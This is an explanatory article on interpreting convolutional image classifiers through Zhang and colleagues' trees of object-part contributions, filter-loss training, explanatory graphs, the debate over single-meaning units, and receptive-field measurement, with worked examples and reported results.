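# Explaining a convolutional network's decisions as a tree of object-part contributions

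## What it means to explain an image classifier by object parts

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category it can recognise. For most of the 2010s the standard design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that detect simple patterns in the pixels and then combine them into larger ones. These networks classify well, but each score depends on so many learned weights that nobody can tell the reason for it by reading them. Explaining a classifier by object parts is an attempt to give a reason in ordinary terms, for example by stating how much the head, torso and feet in a photograph each contributed to the score for "bird".

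In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to compute such statements for all the training images of a category and arrange them in a tree. Nodes near the root describe patterns that many images share, and each leaf describes a single image.

### From pixels to a score

A colour photograph of a bird, 227 pixels wide and 227 high, enters the network as a 227 × 227 × 3 block of numbers, with one grid each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. In AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, each first-layer filter measures 11 × 11 × 3 and so has 363 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and stores the sum of the products plus a constant. It then moves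 the filter four pixels along and repeats. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the notes to a Stanford course on computer vision, shows that 55 positions fit across the image and 55 down it, so each filter produces a 55 × 55 grid of responses, called its feature map. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 feature maps.

Because a filter applies the same weights at every position, its feature map shows where in the image one pattern occurs. In the first layer, the patterns are edges and colour contrasts. Deeper layers tend to pick up larger structures. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives eyes and letters as examples. This makes it conceivable to explain a classifier by object parts. If a filter deep in the network responds only to birds' heads, its feature map shows where the head is and how strongly the filter responded to it.

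Between the convolutional layers, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and pooling shrinks the grids. The last convolutional layer (the top convolutional layer, from here on) represents the image of the bird as a stack of coarse grids, one for each of several hundred filters. In the VGG family of networks, each grid is 14 × 14.

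Each unit in the fully connected layers that follow multiplies every number from the previous layer by a separate weight and adds up the results. ReLUs also sit between these layers. The last layer outputs one number per category, which is that category's score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, but the explanations here concern the score before that step.

In the top feature maps, the activations of different filters and positions are still separate. The fully connected layers then combine them into a single score for "bird", which doesn't indicate which parts of the bird contributed to it.

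### What a heat map leaves out

The usual remedy is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the photograph that raised the score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave one of the best-known recipes. For the category in question, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every response in the top feature maps, which means asking how much the score would change if that response rose slightly. Average these gradients over each filter's map to get one weight per filter, written $\alpha_k$ for filter $k$. Multiply each feature map $A^k$ by its weight, add the maps together position by position, and set negative totals to zero:

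$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse grid the size of the feature maps, which software then stretches over the photograph.

The sum over $k$ loses information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at one position on the bird's head a beak filter adds 0.5 and a crown filter adds 0.3, while a filter for spotted plumage adds 0.1 at each of ten positions on the torso. The heat map then has one bright point of 0.8 on the head and ten faint points on the torso. A viewer will conclude that the head contributed most to the decision, although the torso contributed 1.0 in total and the head only 0.8. The viewer also can't tell that the bright point came from two patterns.

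In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined a network's prediction of "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The heat map marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or shape of those features mattered, or how important they were compared with the feathers. When the researchers computed a separate map for each filter and added up the relevance in each, the dotted texture of the plumage was the most relevant feature. Keeping the filters separate can therefore make heat maps more informative. But the researchers chose the names "red spot" and "dots" by looking at example images, and any method that explains in words needs a source for those words.

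Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is harsher. In her example, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the maps of evidence for "husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph with a cat and a dog in which the map for "cat" covers only the cat. I think these examples are compatible, since a map can separate two objects in different places without showing why the same region counts towards one label more than another.

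Grad-CAM and the tree of Zhang and colleagues start from the same numbers, the products of a filter's averaged gradient and each of its responses. These products form one grid per filter. Grad-CAM adds the grids together across filters to get a total for each position, while Zhang and colleagues add up each grid across its positions to get a total for each filter, apart from a change of scale. A total per filter is useful only if a person can tell what the filter represents, which is often impossible in an ordinary network. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes filters that respond to both the head and the tail of an object.

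### A tree of part contributions

Zhang and colleagues want to explain a network's decision with statements such as "a head filter contributes 2.32%, and a feet filter contributes 0.72%." The version of their diagram published at CVPR in 2019 adds a torso filter at 1.21%. The percentages are small because each belongs to one filter among hundreds; the head's total contribution is the sum over all filters labeled "head". Their motivating example is a recommended surgery plan, where people would want a quantitative explanation as well as the plan itself. They set aside the harder problem of why training leads a network to encode, say, an animal's front legs and not its rear legs.

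The construction has four steps:

1. Zhang and colleagues retrain the network with an added objective, the filter loss, which pushes each filter in the top convolutional layer to respond to a single object part.
2. They give each filter a part name, by inspecting the image regions it responds to or by finding the nearest annotated part.
3. For each image they use the gradient of the score to write that score, approximately, as a sum of contributions from the filters.
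4. They cluster the images' lists of filter weights into a tree, merging similar ones until a few general patterns stand just below the root.

The first step alters and retrains the network so that the tree can explain it. The tree's findings therefore may not hold for the original network.

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual decision tree, in which branches correspond to decision criteria and leaves to outcomes. Such a tree for birds might test whether the beak is hooked, then whether the breast is streaked, and end in the name of a species. Each node of an explanatory tree instead holds a decision mode, which is a list of filter weights shared by a group of images, and each leaf of the explanatory tree for birds is a training photograph rather than a species name.

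The tree explains the network's classifications but does not replace the network. Zhang and Zhu write that it "is not designed for classification". This distinguishes it from trees that are themselves the classifier and from trees trained to imitate a network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues do check how well the tree's estimated scores would classify images, to gauge how much information the tree has lost.

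Placing a new photograph in the tree also requires the network. The network first computes the score, and a backward pass through it then gives the gradient, from which comes the photograph's own list of filter weights, its rationale $\mathbf{g}_i$. Starting at the root, the procedure compares this list with the weights $\mathbf{w}_v$ of each child node $v$ and moves to the closest:

$$\hat{v} = \operatorname{argmax}_{v}\; \mathrm{cosine}(\mathbf{g}_i, \mathbf{w}_v)$$

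The cosine measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction, and equals 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that head filters might contribute most to the score of a standing bird and wing filters to that of a flying bird, in which case the two photographs would go down different branches. The path from root to leaf describes one computation in increasingly specific terms, rather than listing steps that the network went through.

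### Readable, in agreement, or true to the process

A reader may take the statement "the head contributed this much" to be understandable, to account accurately for the score, or to describe how the network arrived at the score. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

Readability is the easiest requirement to meet. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), on language models, uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it. A wrong part name can produce such an explanation. Suppose a filter named "head" actually responds to the branch behind the head. The explanation reads just as well as it would if the name were right. Names only sort the filters' contributions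 into groups, so the wrong name does not change the total, and comparing the total with the network's score would never reveal the mistake.

Agreement with the output can be measured by comparing the score that the explanation implies with the score that the network gave. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and that a user cannot tell which cases those are. She also shows why even near-perfect agreement would not establish how the model works. Models that predict re-arrest typically use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she discusses. An explanation that cited race could therefore match such a model's predictions closely even if the model never used race.

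For the claim about process, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the model's own, layer by layer. By the second standard, an explanatory tree covers very little of the process. It takes the responses of the top convolutional layer as given, so it doesn't explain how the network came to detect a head. It also leaves out the intermediate results of the fully connected layers and has only weights that link the filters to the final score. At most, it describes how the score depends on the filters for images of one category.

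Even an explanation that closely matches a network's internal behaviour may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different sub-networks reproduced the behaviour without error, and each had several possible interpretations. More than one algorithm also perfectly passed tests that intervened on internal values. An image classifier is vastly larger, so these counts do not carry over to it, but the result makes it hard to argue from close agreement alone that a tree gives the only valid explanation of a score.

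Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation because the filter loss only roughly matches each filter to an object part, and because each decision mode leaves out the least important filters.

### Where part-based trees stand today

The experiments come from an earlier period of computer vision. Zhang and colleagues worked with AlexNet and three VGG networks, and they report that the filter loss is incompatible with residual networks' skip connections, which carry a signal past intermediate layers. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers, which are built around a different operation called attention, began taking over in 2021.

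Trees and graphs are still a recognised form of explanation. Wan and colleagues class them as "structured representations" and rate them as easy to understand but hard to construct, because someone has to define the nodes, edges or rules carefully. Heat maps are far easier to produce and more common. The survey's ratings are qualitative, and its numerical comparisons cover heat-map methods and concept-based models, so neither measures how faithful trees tend to be.

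Researchers are still working on both shortcomings of the heat map. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) explains predictions with a graph of visual concepts, each scored for importance, and applies this method to skin lesions and everyday objects. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) keeps heat maps but gives each one a name, such as "pointy ears", in a residual network tested on 500 ImageNet categories.

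## Training filters to respond to a single object part

The tree of part contributions labels each filter with one object part, so it cannot properly represent a filter that responds to both the head and the leg of a cat. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) proposed a training method that makes such mixed filters rarer, and the tree relies on this method.

The method starts with a network pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It modifies the last convolutional layer, adds another layer of the same kind on top, and fine-tunes the whole network on the categories it should recognise. Nobody marks the parts in the photographs or decides which filter should respond to which part. The method adds a filter loss, which changes what the filters learn, and a mask layer, which deletes responses far from a filter's strongest one. Both use the same set of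 templates.

### Templates for a single peak

A template is a grid of numbers, the same size as the feature map, that describes how a filter should respond if its part is at a given position. A feature map with $n$ rows and $n$ columns has $n^2$ positive templates, one for each position, and one negative template for images in which the part does not appear. The positive template for position $\mu$ has this entry in row $i$ and column $j$:

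$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

The double bars denote the number of steps from the cell to $\mu$ along rows and columns. The constant $\beta$, about 4, sets how steeply the values fall, and $\tau$ is a small positive scale, $0.5/n^2$. Every entry of the negative template is $-\tau$.

On a 3 × 3 map, leaving out the factor $\tau$, the cell at $\mu$ gets 1 and a cell one step away gets $1 - 4/3 = -1/3$. Two steps away the formula gives $1 - 8/3 = -5/3$, which the lower limit replaces with −1. The templates for the centre and for the bottom right corner are therefore:

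$$T_{\text{centre}} = \tau\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1\\ -\tfrac13 & 1 & -\tfrac13\\ -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1\end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{corner}} = \tau\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & -\tfrac13\\ -1 & -\tfrac13 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that a filter gives these invented responses to a photograph, with a strong peak in the centre and a weaker one in the corner:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 6 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

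A template's fit score is the sum of each response multiplied by the template's entry in the same place. The centre template scores $6 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 - 3 = 2\tfrac13$, the corner template $3 - 6 - 1 - 1 = -5$, and the negative template $-11$, all times $\tau$, so the centre template fits best. Without the 3 in the corner, its score would be $5\tfrac13\tau$. The positive templates fall to −1 instead of stopping at zero so that a second peak lowers the score even if the main peak stays the same.

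On the 14 × 14 maps of VGG-16, with $\beta = 4$, the entries of a positive template are above zero only within three steps of its centre, in a diamond of at most 25 of the map's 196 cells.

### The filter loss

The next step turns these fits into probabilities. For a feature map $x$ and a part location $\mu$,

$$p(x \mid \mu) = \frac{1}{Z_\mu} \exp\Big(\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Big)$$

where $Z_\mu$ is the sum of the same exponential over the filter's maps for all training images. The filter loss is minus the mutual information between the feature maps $X$ and the part locations $\Omega$, which include a dummy location $\mu^-$ for "not in this image":

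$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\sum_{\mu \in \Omega} p(\mu) \sum_x p(x \mid \mu)\,\log \frac{p(x \mid \mu)}{p(x)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The loss would be zero if the feature maps gave no information about where the part was, and lowest if every map identified the location with certainty. Zhang and colleagues choose the prior $p(\mu)$ so that all the templates, including the negative one, are equally likely. A 3 × 3 map has ten templates, so each has a prior of 1/10 and the loss cannot fall below $-\ln 10$, or about −2.3.

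The loss can also be written as three terms:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -H(\Omega) + H(\Omega' \mid X) + \sum_x p(\Omega^+, x)\,H(\Omega^+ \mid X = x)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $\Omega^+$ stands for all the real locations, and $\Omega'$ distinguishes only whether the part is present or absent. The first term is constant because the prior is fixed. The second is the uncertainty about whether the part is in the image. Zhang and colleagues call this inter-category entropy because each part is supposed to belong to one category. A filter lowers it by responding only to one category, such as birds. The third term, spatial entropy, is the remaining uncertainty about where the part is when it is present.

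Suppose a feature map leaves a 10% chance that the part is absent, a 60% chance that it is in the centre and a 30% chance that it is in the corner. The total entropy is about 0.90 nats, of which uncertainty about presence accounts for 0.33. If the part is present, it is twice as likely to be in the centre as in the corner, which gives an entropy of 0.64. Weighted by the 90% chance of presence, this contributes the other 0.57. Removing the corner peak would reduce the uncertainty about location, but the uncertainty about presence would remain for training on other categories to reduce.

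During training, the algorithm assigns each filter to the category whose images produce the largest total response. The filter's target is the positive template centred on its strongest response for images of that category, and the negative template for all other images. As long as a response map fits its target better than it fits the templates on average, the update raises responses where the target is positive and lowers them where it is negative. The algorithm adds this update, with a small weight, to the usual update for classification errors.

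Each target comes from the filter's strongest response, so training reinforces that response. The loss does not favour parts that have names. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in the journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, that a filter may learn to respond to half a head or to the region where the torso meets the tail.

### The mask layer

The mask layer acts on the responses themselves. It finds the filter's strongest response, takes the positive template centred there, multiplies the feature map by it cell by cell, and sets negative products to zero:

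$$x^{\text{masked}} = \max\{x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\, 0\}$$

In the 3 × 3 example, the mask keeps the 6 in the centre, scaled by $\tau$, and deletes the 3 in the corner and both 1s, so the later layers do not receive the corner response. On a 14 × 14 map, the mask keeps the responses in a small diamond around the peak and weakens them towards the diamond's edge.

The network applies masks both in training and in use. Because the category of a new image is unknown, it applies a positive template to every image, even one without the part. A bird-head filter that responds weakly to gravel therefore still passes on a single peak.

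A mask would give any filter a single cluster of responses, even a filter trained without the filter loss, but it cannot make that cluster fall on the same part in every image. If a filter responds most strongly to the head in one image and to the leg in another, each masked map shows a single cluster, but the filter still doesn't represent a single part.

### What the method assumes

The templates allow one peak per image, so the method assumes one object per image. If an image contained two birds, a filter that correctly detected heads would peak at both heads, and the loss would penalise one of those peaks. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues first crop each photograph to a single animal.

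The method also assumes that categories do not share parts. It treats a dog's eye and a cat's eye as different patterns with different surroundings, and each filter should respond to only one pattern, so each category needs its own filters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that with many categories, each would get only a few. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its top convolutional layer, which would be about one filter for every two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

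Another difficulty is that the filter loss discourages shapes that recur across the object, treating them as texture, although two eyes can survive as separate filters because their surroundings mirror each other. Texture can be the most important cue, as in the Northern Flicker example. A filter for that bird's dotted plumage responds all over the body, so the loss would penalise it and the mask would discard most of its responses. A network trained this way might have to recognise the bird by its head instead, and an explanation that correctly credits the head would not apply to the original network.

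Finally, the method does not suit residual networks, because their skip connections mix patterns from several filters in a single feature map.

### Tests on photographs with annotated parts

To test whether each filter responded to a single object part, Zhang and colleagues used three collections of photographs in which people had marked the parts. VOC Part outlines the parts of six kinds of animal, CUB200-2011 gives the positions of 15 landmarks on 11,800 birds, and a set drawn from ImageNet has boxes around the heads and legs of 30 kinds of animal.

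One measure, part interpretability, tests whether a filter's region overlaps a marked part. For each filter, the researchers keep the strongest 0.5% of its responses over all positions and test images, and project them back onto the images to find the filter's region. They then divide the overlap between this region and a part by the total area the two cover. If the result exceeds 0.2, the filter counts as matching that part in that image. A filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best part.

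The threshold is fairly lenient. Two regions of equal size pass if they share just over a third of their area. The parts are also large, and a bird's "torso" includes its neck and wings. Because a filter's score depends only on its best part, the filter can also match a second part in the same image without a direct penalty.

For networks that separate one animal from random images in VOC Part, average part interpretability rose from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet. The gains were uneven. The score for VGG-16's filters for dogs rose from 0.534 to 0.900, but the average for VGG-S, another VGG network, reached only 0.390, and its score for sheep fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

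The other measure, location instability, does without outlines. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, its strongest response should stay at a steady distance from the head. For landmark $k$ in image $I$, let $d_I$ be the distance from the landmark to the centre of the region behind the strongest response, divided by the image's diagonal. Then

$$D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\mathrm{var}_I\,[d_I]}$$

is the standard deviation of that distance over the 100 images with the strongest responses. Averaging over landmarks and filters gives the network's location instability, and lower values are better. This measure accepts parts without names and doesn't depend on estimating the size of the region that a filter responds to. It does depend on the animal's shape staying roughly constant, and Zhang and colleagues note that it would fail for the head and tail of a snake.

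On VOC Part, VGG-16's location instability fell from 0.139 to 0.096. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is from about 44 pixels to about 30, still a sizeable variation for a cropped image of a bird.

Individual filters also became better detectors. The peak response of a single VGG-16 filter distinguished birds from random images with an average accuracy of 82.4%, up from 72.1%. People who named the filters found that 36.5% of those in the bird network responded to the torso, 21.2% to the neck and 19.2% to the head. In the cat network, more than half responded to the eyes.

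The retrained networks were less accurate in the two-way task. In VOC Part, VGG-16 dropped from 98.66% to 95.39%, so its error rate more than tripled. The loss was smaller elsewhere, and AlexNet lost only a quarter of a point on birds in CUB200-2011. Accuracy rose in tasks with several categories. With a softmax output on the six VOC animals, VGG-16 went from 89.71% to 91.60% and VGG-S from 78.15% to 86.13%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier. Some of the improvement may also come from the retrained networks' extra convolutional layer, which the ordinary networks in the comparison lack.

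### Which gains come from training and which from masking

The journal version contains the comparison needed to separate the two additions. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks with the extra layer and the masks but without the filter loss, and others with an ordinary extra layer and neither addition. Location instability in the top convolutional layer, for VOC Part, came out as follows:

| Network | Original | Ordinary extra layer | Masks only | Masks and filter loss |
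|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

Almost all of the improvement is present before the filter loss is added. Adding the loss changes the averages by only 0.001 or 0.002, and for VGG-16 it makes them slightly worse. On CUB200-2011, an ordinary extra layer alone lowers VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and the full method lowers it to 0.076.

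The filter loss matters more one layer down, in the network's original last layer. Masks alone reduce instability there from 0.139 to 0.134, and adding the loss reduces it to 0.126. On the 30 ImageNet animals, instability falls from 0.142 to 0.136 with masks alone and to 0.118 with the loss added, so the loss accounts for three quarters of the improvement.

How the measure works may explain the difference. It uses only the position of the strongest response, and a mask cannot move that position because the template is highest there. Masking can therefore help in the lower layer only indirectly, by changing what the network learns. The top layer's filters, however, combine maps that the lower layer's masks have already reduced to one cluster each, and this alone probably makes the filters' peaks steadier.

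The filter loss most clearly affects purity, the share of a filter's total response that falls inside the mask before the mask removes the rest. On VOC Part, it raises average purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. However, 43% of the response in VGG-16 and more than half in the two smaller networks still lies outside the mask. The neat single-part maps in the published pictures show the responses after masking has removed this portion.

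The filter loss also makes filters more selective between categories. In VGG-16 networks with a logistic output, adding the loss to the masks raised the average peak response from 40.5 to 948.9 on a filter's own category and from 12.9 to 81.5 on other categories. The ratio between the two rose from about 3 to nearly 12. Selectivity increased in all six combinations of network and output that the researchers tested, though only slightly in some. Filters still responded to other animals, although the method is meant to keep them inactive on those images.

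Part interpretability rises from 0.495 in the ordinary network to 0.770 in the retrained one, but some of this rise may come from masking rather than training. Zhang and colleagues compute the retrained network's score after masking, while the ordinary network has no masks. Masking deletes stray responses, which shrinks a filter's region and so tends to raise its overlap with a part. They report no score for masks alone, so how much of the rise is due to training is unknown.

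The masks are part of the retrained network, so the responses they remove never reach the fully connected layers. An explanation can therefore ignore those responses without omitting anything that affected the score. The part names are a weaker element of the explanation, because a filter's name is accurate only if the filter responds to the same part across images. Good-looking masked maps do not show that it does, and the filter loss makes the top layer's peaks only slightly steadier.

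### Splitting mixed filters instead of retraining them

From the same research group, *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) describes an alternative that adds neither a filter loss nor masks to the network. A filter may respond to both a horse's head and its neck, so the method splits its responses into several part patterns. Each pattern becomes a node in an explanatory graph, and edges link it to patterns in the layer above.

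The method assumes that real parts stay at consistent distances from one another, while noise does not. It treats the responses in a feature map as points and models them with a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, one per node, plus a catch-all component for noise. Below the top layer, a cluster's expected position depends on where the linked patterns above it appear in the same image. If the pattern for a horse's face has moved left, the method looks for the ear further left too. The algorithm works from the top layer down, alternating between assigning responses to nodes and adjusting the nodes' positions and links.

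*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives each VGG-16 filter 20 or 40 nodes, depending on the layer. On CUB200-2011, location instability was 0.0638 for the nodes and 0.1398 for whole filters. The method also worked on residual networks, which the filter loss does not cover. In a 50-layer residual network, instability fell from 0.1328 to 0.0848.

These figures are not comparable with those for the filter loss, although they look better, because they cover only the 500 highest-scoring patterns, on the 20 images where each scored highest. The algorithm also selects patterns for their steady relative positions, which should almost automatically lower this measure. A test of part localisation gives more independent support. The researchers attached part names to the nodes using very few annotated examples and then located the parts in new photographs. On CUB200-2011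 the average error was 0.086 in normalised distance, compared with 0.233 for the best rival method. On VOC Part the nodes also had the lowest average error, although five of the nine rival methods located the parts of cows more accurately.

An explanatory graph needs no retraining, which is an advantage when the goal is to explain the original network. But it only describes what is in the feature maps and where, with no weights linking its nodes to the score for "bird". It also leaves out textures and noise that may have influenced that score. A tree of contributions built on such nodes would need a way to divide each filter's contribution among them and to account for the remainder.

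### Whether ordinary units already have one meaning

Retraining and splitting are both based on the belief that ordinary filters mix unrelated patterns. Network Dissection, published by Bau and colleagues in 2017, was an early way to check this, and the part interpretability score derives from it. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method compares the strongest 0.5% of a filter's responses with labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and counts an overlap above 0.04 as a match. A filter can pass this test while its weaker responses follow something else. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists Network Dissection among the early studies that found units closely aligned with recognisable concepts.

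However, InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, contains a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers attributed such cases to superposition, the idea that a network with too few units stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. The usual remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites a layer's responses as a combination of a few features from a larger set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers.

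In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original examples, now describes the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its response.

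Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. AlexNet and the VGG networks date from the same period, so their mixed filters may also result from old designs, but Cammarata's figures are only for InceptionV1.

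Filters with mixed meanings are one reason to retrain a network for a tree of part contributions. Another is that even a filter with a single meaning might not represent an object part. A V-shape detector is coherent, but filing its contribution to the "cat" score under "head" would lose that coherent meaning. The essay also reports more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. The filter loss would discourage such units because it pushes each filter towards a single category.

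How clean the units are also depends on what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also worries that knowing some of what a unit does won't guarantee a complete picture. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

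The rest of the recent evidence comes from language models, whose units respond to text and have no position in an image. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a unit's positive and negative responses count as separate poles. Tigges and colleagues found that most units in a related model have a single dominant function, though some are "genuinely polysemantic", with several unrelated functions. Neither result measures how often a VGG-16 filter responds to both a bird's head and its feet.

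*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, also covers only language models. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a unit respond and what it adds to the model's output, and found that units add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A unit could still have different roles on different occasions. For example, one unit adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, yet an automated description of what activates the unit doesn't mention John. An image filter could have the same problem, because a part name describes what the filter responds to, while the filter's contribution depends on how later layers use that response.

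## Finding what a filter responds to and giving it a part name

After training with the filter loss and masks, each filter in the top convolutional layer passes on roughly one peak per photograph. That peak is a number in one cell of a coarse grid. Before a tree can attribute some of a score to the head, someone has to find the pixels that produced the peak and name the part they show. Zhang and colleagues took their method for finding the pixels from an earlier study of scene recognition. Their method for naming the part is much simpler and easier to get wrong.

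### Measuring the region behind a response

The theoretical receptive field of a response is the set of pixels that can affect it. The sizes of the filters and the steps between their positions determine how large it is. In pool5, the last pooling layer of a network built like AlexNet, the field is a square 195 pixels wide, which covers most of a 227-pixel photograph. Knowing that something in this square excited a filter therefore does little to show whether the filter responds to a head or a tail.

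Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the region that matters in practice, the empirical receptive field. They used two networks with the same design. Places-CNN had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores, and ImageNet-CNN had learned ImageNet's 1,000 object categories. For each filter, the procedure runs as follows:

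1. Pass about 200,000 photographs through the network and keep the ones that excite the filter most.
2. Cover an 11 × 11 square of one photograph with a random patch, save the result, move the patch three pixels and repeat. This gives about 5,000 copies of each photograph.
3. Pass every copy through the network and record how much the filter's response changes. The changes, laid out by the patch's position, form a discrepancy map.
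4. Shift each photograph's map so that the location of the filter's peak lies at the centre.
5. Average the shifted maps.

Suppose a filter responds to a photograph of a bird with a value of 10. The response drops to 4 when the eye is covered and to 7 when the beak is covered, but stays at 10 when the branch is covered. The map then has a value of 6 at the eye, 3 at the beak and 0 at the branch. It may also mark an accidental feature, such as a leaf beside the beak. Few other photographs have a leaf in that place, so averaging the maps across photographs weakens the leaf's mark and keeps the marks at the eye and beak.

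The measured regions turned out much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in the deeper layers (widths in pixels):

| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN, measured | ImageNet-CNN, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

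In pool5 of Places-CNN, the measured square has about a seventh of the theoretical area, which is small enough to isolate a bird's head in a cropped photograph. The squares are nearly the same width in both networks even though the networks learned different tasks, so the size probably depends more on the architecture than on the task. The widths vary more between filters in deeper layers, so one standard size would be wrong for many of the filters a tree uses.

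Averaging works well only if the filter responds to much the same shape each time. If it responds to a head in one photograph and a leg in another, the centred maps superimpose the two, and their average describes neither. When Zhang and colleagues compared their retrained networks with ordinary ones, they found that many ordinary filters had no consistent outline to align, so they drew a round region at each strong response instead. Retrained filters suit the method better, but a wing that is folded in one photograph and spread in the next would still blur the average.

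### Why the centre of the region counts most

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), explains mathematically why the regions are so small. They measured a pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the response with respect to that pixel, meaning how much the response changes when the pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the set of pixels whose influence is not negligible.

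The simplest case is a single row of pixels and a stack of layers that each add up neighbouring pairs of values. After four layers, five pixels feed into one output. The pixel at either end can reach the output by only one path, its neighbour by four and the middle pixel by six, so their influences are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. As the number of layers grows, this pattern approaches the bell curve known as a Gaussian. For $n$ layers of filters that are $k$ pixels wide and have equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

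$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

while the theoretical width is $n(k-1)+1$. With filters three pixels wide, five layers have a theoretical width of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Twenty layers have a theoretical width of 41 and a standard deviation of 3.7. Four times the depth nearly quadruples the theoretical field but only doubles the spread of influence, so the effective share of the field shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

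The derivation also covers random weights, but it relies on simplifying assumptions. ReLUs make the curve less regular and make it depend on the photograph, and training widens it. In a residual network that labels street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. Both this method and that of Zhou and colleagues find a region far smaller than the architecture allows, but their figures are not directly comparable, because a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change and the patch wipes out 121 pixels at once.

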